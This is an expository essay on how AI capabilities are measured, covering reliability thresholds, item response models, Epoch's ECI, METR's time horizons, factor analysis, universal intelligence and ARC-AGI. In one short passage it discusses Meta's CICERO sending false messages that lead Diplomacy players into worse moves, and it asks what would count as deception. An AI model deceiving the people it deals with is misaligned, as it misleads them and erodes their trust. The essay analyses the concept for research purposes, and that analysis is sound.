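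Including propensities also made predictions of which questions a model would get right slightly more accurate. Accuracy here is the chance that the predictor rated a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. On questions that a model should sometimes have declined to answer, adding propensities raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.693 for models told to be neither too bold nor too timid. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark and close to zero when it had.

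A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 28 propensities, including altruism, neuroticism and a need for power. One language model wrote the questions, each with an intended band, and another judged the band for each question without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions, and both limits were within one level on 83.2%. Deciding how much altruism a situation calls for evidently takes more interpretation than deciding whether 57 is the right sum.

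### How often is "reliably"?

Harding and Sharadin don't say how often a model must succeed. They think this depends on the capability, since a single instance of hate speech may be enough to worry about. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four related items (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

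| What the model had to do | Result for the five best of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Answer correctly on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Succeed at least once in repeated tries | 100% |
| Answer all four related questions correctly across repeated tries | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

The same models can therefore do these tasks perfectly by one standard and fail about one family in seven by another. Small error rates add up quickly. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, but 20 in a row only 54%. Someone who checks every answer may be happy with the first standard in the table, while someone who lets a model work unsupervised needs the last. They can choose a standard by considering how serious an error would be, without taking a view about intelligence.

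Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions in general. Each question also needed "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in a model with such impressive abilities. This relies on the ordinary expectation that a person who can prove difficult theorems can also count mugs. Anyone who concludes from such failures that a model can't really be intelligent is relying on that expectation too, though the finding that the model sometimes miscounts mugs doesn't depend on it.

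It can also be hard to tell from the exam which ability a model lacks. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a model that fails on the mugs may be able to count but unable to see which mugs are steaming.

### Objections from the philosophy of ability

Philosophers have criticised the simple conditional analysis since at least the 1950s. In the 1960s Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer objected that a person might be certain to succeed if they tried but be unable to try. Similarly, an AI model might be trained against hate speech so effectively that no prompt ever gets it to attempt any. It seems natural to say that the training has removed the model's ability to produce hate speech, even though it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

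Harding and Sharadin reply that they could adopt an amendment by Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues. On this version, someone can do X if some action is practically available to them and they would typically do X if they tried that action. This also helps with a dancer who flails whenever she tries to dance, because she might dance well by trying to follow the music. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. The perfectly trained model then lacks the ability to produce hate speech, because no action that leads to it is available. But likelihood comes in degrees, so somebody still has to decide whether an action with a one-in-a-million chance counts as available.

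Another objection concerns outside obstacles. If someone wraps a vase in thick bubble wrap, it isn't clear whether you can still break it. Harding and Sharadin answer that you keep the general ability to break the vase but can't break it in this situation. In the same way, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to write hate speech, though the filtered product can't produce any. Conversely, a model that has memorised the answer to every question it will ever meet can answer them in its job but lacks the general ability to answer questions of that kind.

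One might also object that only agents can try to do things. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents, and they don't need one for addition, since their test refers only to inputs and outputs. But they accept that no behavioural test can separate two capabilities that always produce the same outputs. Their example is genuinely understanding language and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. In such cases they suggest looking inside the model, which can help only if someone has already decided what understanding would look like inside a model.

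### Adding, reasoning and deceiving

Arithmetic determines which answers are correct when a model adds two-digit integers, and which changes to the input should change the answer. People who disagree completely about intelligence can still agree on whether a model has this ability, once they have also chosen the conditions and a standard of reliability.

The word "reasons" is much less definite. In one common test, a model has to judge whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Harding and Sharadin describe a 2019 study which found that BERT, an early language model from Google, got its high scores largely by using simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. By that rule, "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". This case is easy to judge, because the rule fails on new examples and wouldn't count as inference under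 any definition.

In other cases, whether a model has an ability depends on how the ability is defined. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a model that answers a syllogism correctly may only be predicting likely text, citing evidence that performance drops sharply when invented names replace those in a puzzle. If reasoning means following the logical form, new names are an irrelevant change and the model fails the test for trying. But if reasoning includes using what one knows about the things in the puzzle, the change may be relevant, and the drop is much weaker evidence of failure. The conditional analysis works with either definition and gives no reason to choose between them.

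*Semantic Deception* (2025) uses addition to test reasoning. It puts addition problems in increasingly distracting contexts to see whether models can ignore irrelevant cues and find the underlying problem. A model that fails can't reliably add in those contexts, which is useful to know. That it doesn't reason is a further claim, and we don't usually conclude that about people who misread word problems.

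"Deceives" raises similar problems. Harding and Sharadin give the example of CICERO, a program from Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. If CICERO deceives another player whenever it sends a false message that leads them to make a worse move, then a faulty calculator also deceives its users when its wrong answers lead them to make mistakes. If deceiving instead requires the program to represent the truth and aim to make the player believe something else, we need evidence about what happens inside the program as well as the messages it sends.

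Under this analysis, the evaluator makes these decisions, and can often do so without relying on any idea of intelligence. A logician can define valid inference, and a company worried about fraud can define deception by the false beliefs it wants to prevent. An evaluator relies on the ordinary concept of intelligence when they dismiss a method that works on every new problem as "only pattern-matching", and their only reason is that a clever person wouldn't do it that way.

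## What does a single score for general AI capability measure?

Testing a model on addition, reasoning and many other tasks produces a long list of results, but many people want one number. They may want to track how fast AI is improving, which no single benchmark can measure for long. When MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects, came out in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and they can't go much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

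Researchers have therefore built scales that cover many tests and many generations of models. Two of the best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. Both depend on a statistical theory of how a model's ability produces its test results.

### Three ways to score the same answers

*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that even a simple percentage score depends on a theory of capability. Most benchmarks implicitly use classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The evaluator averages the results, giving every question equal weight, and a higher score means more correct answers on questions like those in the benchmark.

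An item response model instead estimates an underlying ability, using the formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues started from. The formula accounts for each question's difficulty and its slope, which is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. A higher score means a higher estimate of that ability.

A skill-mastery model (Jo and Wilson call it a cognitive diagnostic model) replaces the single ability with a list of skills. For example, the question 3 + 4 − 1 needs addition and subtraction. An AI system with both skills answers correctly unless it slips, and one that lacks either skill has to guess. If the chance of a slip is 10% and of a lucky guess 20%, the first system will be right 90% of the time and the second 20%. The evaluator has to decide in advance which skills each question needs, and whether it needs all of them or any one. A higher score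 means the system has mastered more of the skills on the evaluator's list.

Suppose a test has two arithmetic questions with a slope of 1 and two spelling questions with a slope of 2, all equally difficult. Model A gets only the arithmetic right, and model B gets only the spelling right.

| Way of scoring | Model A | Model B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% | A tie |
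| Item response model | −0.42 | 0.42 | B is more able |
| Skill mastery | Probably has arithmetic, lacks spelling | Probably has spelling, lacks arithmetic | Different skills, no overall winner |

An ability of 0 here means a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. B ranks higher in the second row because a correct answer to a question with a steep slope is stronger evidence of ability.

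Jo and Wilson applied these methods to seven open models on eight tasks. Average accuracy and the item response model generally ranked the models in the same order, but their measures of how well a model had done could differ. One Qwen model was equally accurate at picking words from a category and at recognising sarcasm, but the item response model gave it a higher ability estimate on the first task because those questions were harder.

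The choice made a bigger difference to a skill Jo and Wilson called social reasoning. The AI models did badly at recommending films, and under the skill-mastery model, only weak social reasoning could account for this. Jo and Wilson also tried a model in which skills depend on one another, with knowledge of the world as one of the skills. Under that model, missing knowledge accounted for many of the same mistakes, and the AI models scored markedly higher on social reasoning. An evaluator could report either result, depending on how they had diagrammed the skills before the analysis.

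All these theories came from research on people, and they treat mistakes as random once ability is taken into account. AI models' mistakes are less random, since a change of wording or settings can shift many answers in the same direction. Most benchmarks include only one wording of each question, so averaging over more questions from the same writers doesn't remove the problem. Jo and Wilson used several wordings of each question to reduce this problem.

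Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators would state what a higher score means, what skills or structure the tasks involve, and which sources of variation they varied or held fixed. Where possible, evaluators would also check whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory. Developers may only need a quick number that tells them whether a change helped. They accept this use, but point out that people often reuse such numbers to make claims about safety or general progress. Evaluators who use the card still have to choose a theory, but readers can see which one they chose.

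### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI is an item response model that treats a whole benchmark as one question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. If α = 1, C = 2 and D = 1, the expected score is σ(1), or 0.73. As before, the expected score is 0.5 when capability equals difficulty.

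Researchers can use this formula to compare models that took different tests. Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 73% on benchmark X and 50% on benchmark Y. Model B scores 73% on Y, and nobody has run it on X. A's ability is one unit above X's difficulty and equal to Y's, so Y is one unit harder than X. B's ability is one unit above Y's difficulty and therefore two units above X's. Its expected score on X is σ(2), or 88%.

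The reasoning is circular in a way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. Epoch estimates both at once, which it can do consistently if enough results overlap. But the estimates only show how difficult a benchmark is for these models, and a different population of models might find it easy.

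Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still give very different information. Epoch assigns the same difficulty, 145.4, to WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

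ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models close to 145, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI changed how the group estimates these numbers. The earlier method found the single set of values that best fitted the results. The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, with a probability for each. For each model's capability, Epoch reports the average and an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Such a comparison can show that one model is very probably ahead even when the two models' intervals overlap.

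These intervals don't cover uncertainty about whether a single dimension of capability underlies all the results, or whether Epoch has chosen suitable benchmarks. The method estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less influence on the ECI. If tact has little to do with coding, the calculation will treat most of the differences in scores on the only test of tact as noise. The statistical model is good at finding what most of the benchmarks have in common, but it can't be used to determine whether that is what people wanted to measure.

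A single number also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. The formula predicts such a gap because FrontierMath is much harder. But it doesn't account for specialisation, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

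### What an ECI point is

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the expected scores, because the formula uses only the difference between them. In the example above, a capability of 102 and a difficulty of 101 still give 0.73. The zero point is therefore a convention. The size of the unit is also a convention, because multiplying all the capabilities and difficulties by ten and dividing all the slopes by ten would leave the scores unchanged. Epoch fixes both by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as thermometer makers used freezing and boiling water. Epoch says that a single ECI value is meaningless without others to compare it with.

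Epoch also says that the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the formula. Suppose all slopes are 1, and replace each capability C with c = eᶜ and each difficulty D with d = eᴰ. The formula becomes:

expected score = c ÷ (c + d)

The expected scores are the same. With a capability of 2 and a difficulty of 1, c is 7.39 and d is 2.72, which again gives 0.73. But models evenly spaced at 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale are now at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. We couldn't use any benchmark result to determine which scale has the equal steps, because both predict the same scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same criticism of both the ECI and IQ, whose intervals come from modelling assumptions.

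This matters for claims about the speed of progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and reported that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses different benchmarks, so its values aren't comparable with Epoch's. METR warned that this index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. The ratio also depends on treating a point gained in 2026 as equal to a point gained in 2024. On the scale in the last formula, the same results would give a different ratio.

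A measure of progress would be easier to interpret if its units meant something outside the statistical model.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR tries to provide such units with its time horizon, which rates each task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming and research, that took people from a few seconds to many hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

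METR fits a logistic curve, as Epoch does, but a task's difficulty now comes from people's working times instead of other models' results. In a simple version, the chance that a model with a horizon of h completes a task of length t is:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The logarithms make each doubling of task length count as one step, and β sets how much each step changes the chance of success. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. It has a 65% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour, and an 80% chance of completing one that takes about 24 minutes. So "two hours" and "24 minutes" can both be accurate descriptions of the same model, at different success rates.

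The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do everything that takes a person two hours, because most of the tasks tested are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

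Rating tasks by how long they take people doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it does require deciding which people to time. METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience, gives them the same instructions as the model, and averages the times of those who succeed. These people don't know the project, so METR compares them to new employees. Someone who already knew the code could be much faster.

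METR also has to define what counts as one task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would take a person 1,000 hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times because many people or many copies of a model could do them at the same time. This reason doesn't depend on the idea that repeating simple work takes little intelligence. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

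Task length still leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, which took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company would learn little from the time horizon about whether GPT-5 could do a particular two-hour job.

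In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too unlike real work for us to learn much from the measure. A computer program has to be able to mark them, so they rarely call for judgement about what a good result would be. They don't involve working with others, and few penalise a single mistake. Witkin adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts much of the criticism of the tasks. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. These findings limit what we can conclude from the absolute figures, but they are weaker evidence against the trend, since a model that improves at tidy tasks may be improving at messy ones too, perhaps more slowly.

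### Why measurement is getting harder

METR can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if the model fails some tasks and succeeds at others. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

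The ECI has a similar problem with benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. When capability changes slightly, the expected score p changes in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same amount of noise produces about five times as much uncertainty in the capability estimate at 95%. In a simplified example, *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath would determine a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would determine it only to within about 4 points.

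Harder tests would help, but they are expensive. The longest tasks in METR's collection take people about 30 hours. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Longer projects also tend to involve other people and changing goals, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did them well.

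Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR expanded its collection in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the drop to a slightly different spread of difficulty among the new tasks, which METR had chosen without rigid criteria. METR thinks the new collection is better, but says that updating it showed the importance of defining which tasks the measure is supposed to represent. Dhar and colleagues face the same choice with their distribution Q.

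Some people check the measures against their own impressions of the models, much as Binet and Simon compared their scale with teachers' opinions. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* complains that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Sonnet was "obviously significantly more capable". If "obviously" means that Sonnet completed jobs that GPT-4 couldn't, the writer is using other evidence of capability. If it means that Sonnet seemed brighter in conversation, the writer is using the ordinary concept of intelligence to judge the measure.

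METR has also tried a scale in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI model would get the same improvement. Below that budget, the model gets more improvement for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People's improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Anyone with a budget can understand this unit, but it depends on wages and computing prices, so a model's horizon could change even if the model didn't.

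### What a common factor shows

A single score would be easier to justify if the results of different tests reflected one ability. Researchers have looked for such an ability using factor analysis, which Spearman invented to study people.

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks, which is a small number of models for so many tasks. They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and concluded that the models' capabilities were not a single thing. The same year, David Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of the variation in scores among 1,232 models on a public leaderboard. In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and again found a strong general factor, along with a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. They left open whether the general factor reflected intelligence or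 only achievement, as a school exam mostly reflects what pupils have learned.

Later work has also found more than one dimension. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described a second dimension in benchmark results, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as strong at agentic tasks and weaker at vision and mathematics. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends Epoch's Bayesian model to four dimensions, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). Four of its ten runs reached a different solution, which moved the dates at which AI would overtake human experts by months or years. The term "fluid intelligence" comes from research on humans, and a more cautious label for that dimension would be a list of the tests that depend on it.

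Even the strongest of these results doesn't establish that models have a general ability. Godfrey Thomson's argument about human test scores applies here too, and AI models have a further reason to show a common factor. Newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better training methods than older ones, and developers use much the same data and methods. Suppose a model's score on each of 12 tests is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the resources that went into the model and is the same for every test. The other is unrelated from test to test. If the shared part has a variance of 4 and the separate part a variance of 1, any two tests will correlate at 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. A single dimension will then account for about 82% of the variance:

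(1 + 11 × 0.8) ÷ 12 = 0.82

But among models with the same resources, a high score on one test would not help predict scores on the others. Similarly, if we tested children from four to fourteen together, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size, because both increase with age.

The factor is real in the sense that something caused the scores to rise together, which makes it a reasonable measure of progress. But the cause may be how developers make models rather than any single ability the models have. Similarly, new cars are faster, safer and more economical than cars from 1960, but not because of a single underlying ability. Researchers could learn more by comparing models of similar age and size from different developers. If the models that do well on one test still tend to do well on the rest, improvement over time and with size can't be the whole explanation. Researchers would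 also have to account for the many models on public leaderboards that are modified copies of a few others, because related models provide much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

The factor also depends on who chose the tests. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. It can't use ratings from head-to-head comparisons, because its formula requires a score between 0 and 1. None of these criteria relies on an idea of intelligence. But judging whether benchmarks are diverse requires some view of which differences between tasks matter, and selecting widely used ones makes the result depend on the choices of everyone who built and adopted them. Epoch compares the ECI to an IQ test and once describes a steep curve as one where "a little extra intelligence goes a long way", but the calculation doesn't depend on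 that wording.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* notes that benchmark developers often select questions because current models get them wrong. A new kind of model may then improve quickly on exactly those questions. This is a reason for caution when two measures agree. Both the ECI and the time horizon suggested that progress sped up in 2024, but the essay on y-axes argues that a shared fault in the tests could explain both results. Regnault's comparison of thermometers had the same limitation.

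### Predicting results on new tasks

The best defence of a general score is that it predicts how models will do on tests that weren't used to calculate it. A score that does this is useful whether or not a single ability causes the results. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one dimension explained about 80% of the variance in standard benchmark scores among dozens of language models. They used a few such dimensions and the results of smaller models to predict, often accurately, how larger models would do on more complex tasks. The ECI also correlates somewhat with the time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon.

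A fair way to test the ECI would be to hide some results, predict them from the ECI, and compare those predictions with ones based only on a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. If the simpler predictions were as accurate, the ECI would add little to the observation that newer and larger models tend to be better. Accurate predictions about unfamiliar kinds of work would also be stronger evidence for the ECI than accurate predictions about another mathematics exam.

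Some evidence suggests that predictions become much worse outside benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons calculated from ECI scores with data from inside two AI companies. It estimates that, at an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The calculated horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to the project, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the calculated horizons three or four times as long. The comparison is rough, because the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own corrections and the rule that the time horizon doubles with every five ECI points came from earlier models.

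In November 2026, Epoch gave real tasks from its staff to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. This doesn't refute the index, because the ECI doesn't specify a score that is enough for a job at Epoch, and it could still have predicted which models would come closest. An employer who wanted to use the ECI for hiring decisions would first have to give the work to models with different scores and see what score, if any, goes with acceptable results.

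## Can a mathematical definition or text-prediction loss replace the ordinary concept?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both depend on which tasks somebody chose to test. One way to avoid that choice is to define intelligence over every possible task and use a mathematical rule to set how much each one counts. Another is to use a language model's average error in predicting text, which developers already calculate during training. Neither calculation refers to cleverness, but people still have to set it up and explain why the result matters.

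### A formula for every possible task

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed, according to Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. They took the common theme to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2007 they turned this into a formula for the "universal intelligence" of an agent π:

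Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, such as a maze or a game of chess against a particular opponent. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.

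In effect, this is a rule for choosing Q, the distribution of tasks that Dhar and colleagues leave open in their definition of generality. The weights come from the lengths of programs, so nobody has to decide whether coding matters more than tact. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they wanted to reward agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen. They started from informal definitions, as in Carnap's method of explication, but their formula doesn't refer to those definitions.

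Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that generates an environment. The definition may still be useful, since William Thomson's temperature scale is defined using an ideal engine that nobody can build. But Thomson's scale doesn't depend on any particular material, whereas universal intelligence depends on the choice of programming language, which affects how long each program is.

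### The choice of machine

A program that generates a chess game may need only a few bits in a language with a built-in chess command, but thousands in a language without one. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore requires a reference machine, an idealised computer whose programs we measure in bits.

Suppose that agent X scores 0.2 in a maze and 1.0 in a card game, while agent Y scores 0.6 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game. On machine P, the maze has a complexity of 3 bits and the card game 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. X's total from these two environments is (0.2 × 1/8) + (1.0 × 1/32), or about 0.056. On machine R, the two complexities are swapped.

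| Reference machine | Maze | Card game | X's total | Y's total | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.056 | 0.078 | Y |
| R | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.131 | 0.031 | X |

The agents are the same in both rows, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either machine.

Mathematicians who study complexity often ignore the choice of machine, because a program for one machine will run on another if we add a translator. The two machines' measurements can therefore differ by no more than the translator's length. If a file has a complexity of a million bits, a 100-bit translator hardly matters. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The simplest environments also receive most of the total weight, and their programs may be shorter than the translator.

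The formula's ideal agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward across all the environments. As Notes from the Circus explains, Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that on some machines AIXI scores close to the minimum, while an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Suppose a machine has a very short program for a world that gives an agent full reward for as long as it does nothing. If every other world needs a long program on that machine, the inactive agent's success in this one world determines the result.

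Supporters of the formula can reply that such a machine is contrived and that we should use a natural one. When Legg and Joel Veness built a practical version of the test in 2011, they based it on a tiny programming language called BF. A language with few commands has less room for hidden biases, which is a good reason for choosing it and doesn't depend on any idea of intelligence. However, there are many tiny languages, and which environments count as simple can depend on the language chosen. Someone might reject a machine because it ranks an idle agent above a chess champion. They may well be right, but they are then using the ordinary concept of intelligence to choose the machine, so the measure still depends on that concept.

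### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can give a program almost any skill if they supply enough training data or write enough of the solution themselves, so Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For one task, and leaving out some of the weights in the full formula, this is roughly:

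efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system couldn't have got from its training examples. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning.

Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new game. The generalisation difficulty is 0.6, and both programs start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.1 and the second needs 1.0, their efficiencies are 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 2 and 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. They would tie on an ordinary benchmark, but the first is four times as efficient by Chollet's definition. Chollet defines these quantities in terms of program length, so they too depend on the choice of machine.

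Chollet's definition is close to the everyday idea, which Michael Hand defends, that intelligent people learn easily. But we can also defend the definition without this idea, because a company whose work changes every month has a practical reason to prefer a system that learns quickly, whatever its managers think about intelligence.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, gives the test-taker a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on knowledge that Chollet believes people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and can be counted. He explicitly chose to rely on this knowledge so that the test could compare AI systems with people fairly. The test is therefore less informative about a system that starts with different knowledge. For example, a program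 that learned new patterns in sound very efficiently could still do badly on coloured grids.

AI systems have since done well on the first two versions of the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first, using far more computing power than the associated contest allowed. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and a version of Google's Gemini 3 scored about 85% on it in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, gives test-takers small games without instructions and compares the number of actions they need with the number people need. The leading models scored below 1% at launch, but developers have released several stronger models since.

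The percentage of puzzles a system solves doesn't measure learning efficiency, because two systems with the same score may have had very different amounts of training. Chollet's definition gives a reason to discount a high score if the developer trained the system on thousands of similar puzzles. Counting a system's actions in ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring learning efficiency as Chollet defines it, but still leaves out everything the system learned before the games began.

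Chollet has also suggested that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Anyone can check whether people find a task easy. But telling vinegar from wine by smell is easy for people and impossible for a language model, and nobody proposes adding it to ARC-AGI. Test designers could leave it out because the test is meant for software that can't smell. But if they leave it out because smelling doesn't take intelligence, they are relying partly on the ordinary concept of intelligence to select the tasks.

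### What prediction loss measures

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In later stages, including reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed using the model's prediction error after pretraining as a "shared benchmark for general intelligence". He also wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on this number, that they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

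To calculate the error, a developer takes text that the model hasn't seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The three values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is 0.77 and the perplexity is about 2.2. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

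Pachocki gives the loss, also called log-perplexity, for several OpenAI models. The table assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula above. The third column is the geometric mean of the probability of the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
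| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |

A small change in loss can matter a lot because some tokens are hard to predict without the relevant ability. To give a high probability to "57" after "23 + 34 =", a model has to add the numbers or remember the sum. To predict the next line of an unfamiliar proof, it may need to follow the argument. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can lower its loss further only by learning harder ones.

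Loss has an advantage over the ECI because its units have a meaning outside the statistical model. Notes from the Circus cites the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones. The length of compressed text meets this condition, since the lengths of two compressed files add up. A better predictor can compress a file into fewer bits. With loss measured in natural logarithms, a million tokens take about 1.43 million bits at a loss of 0.99 and about 1.10 million at 0.76. Equal falls in loss therefore save equal amounts of space, but they aren't necessarily equal gains in capability.

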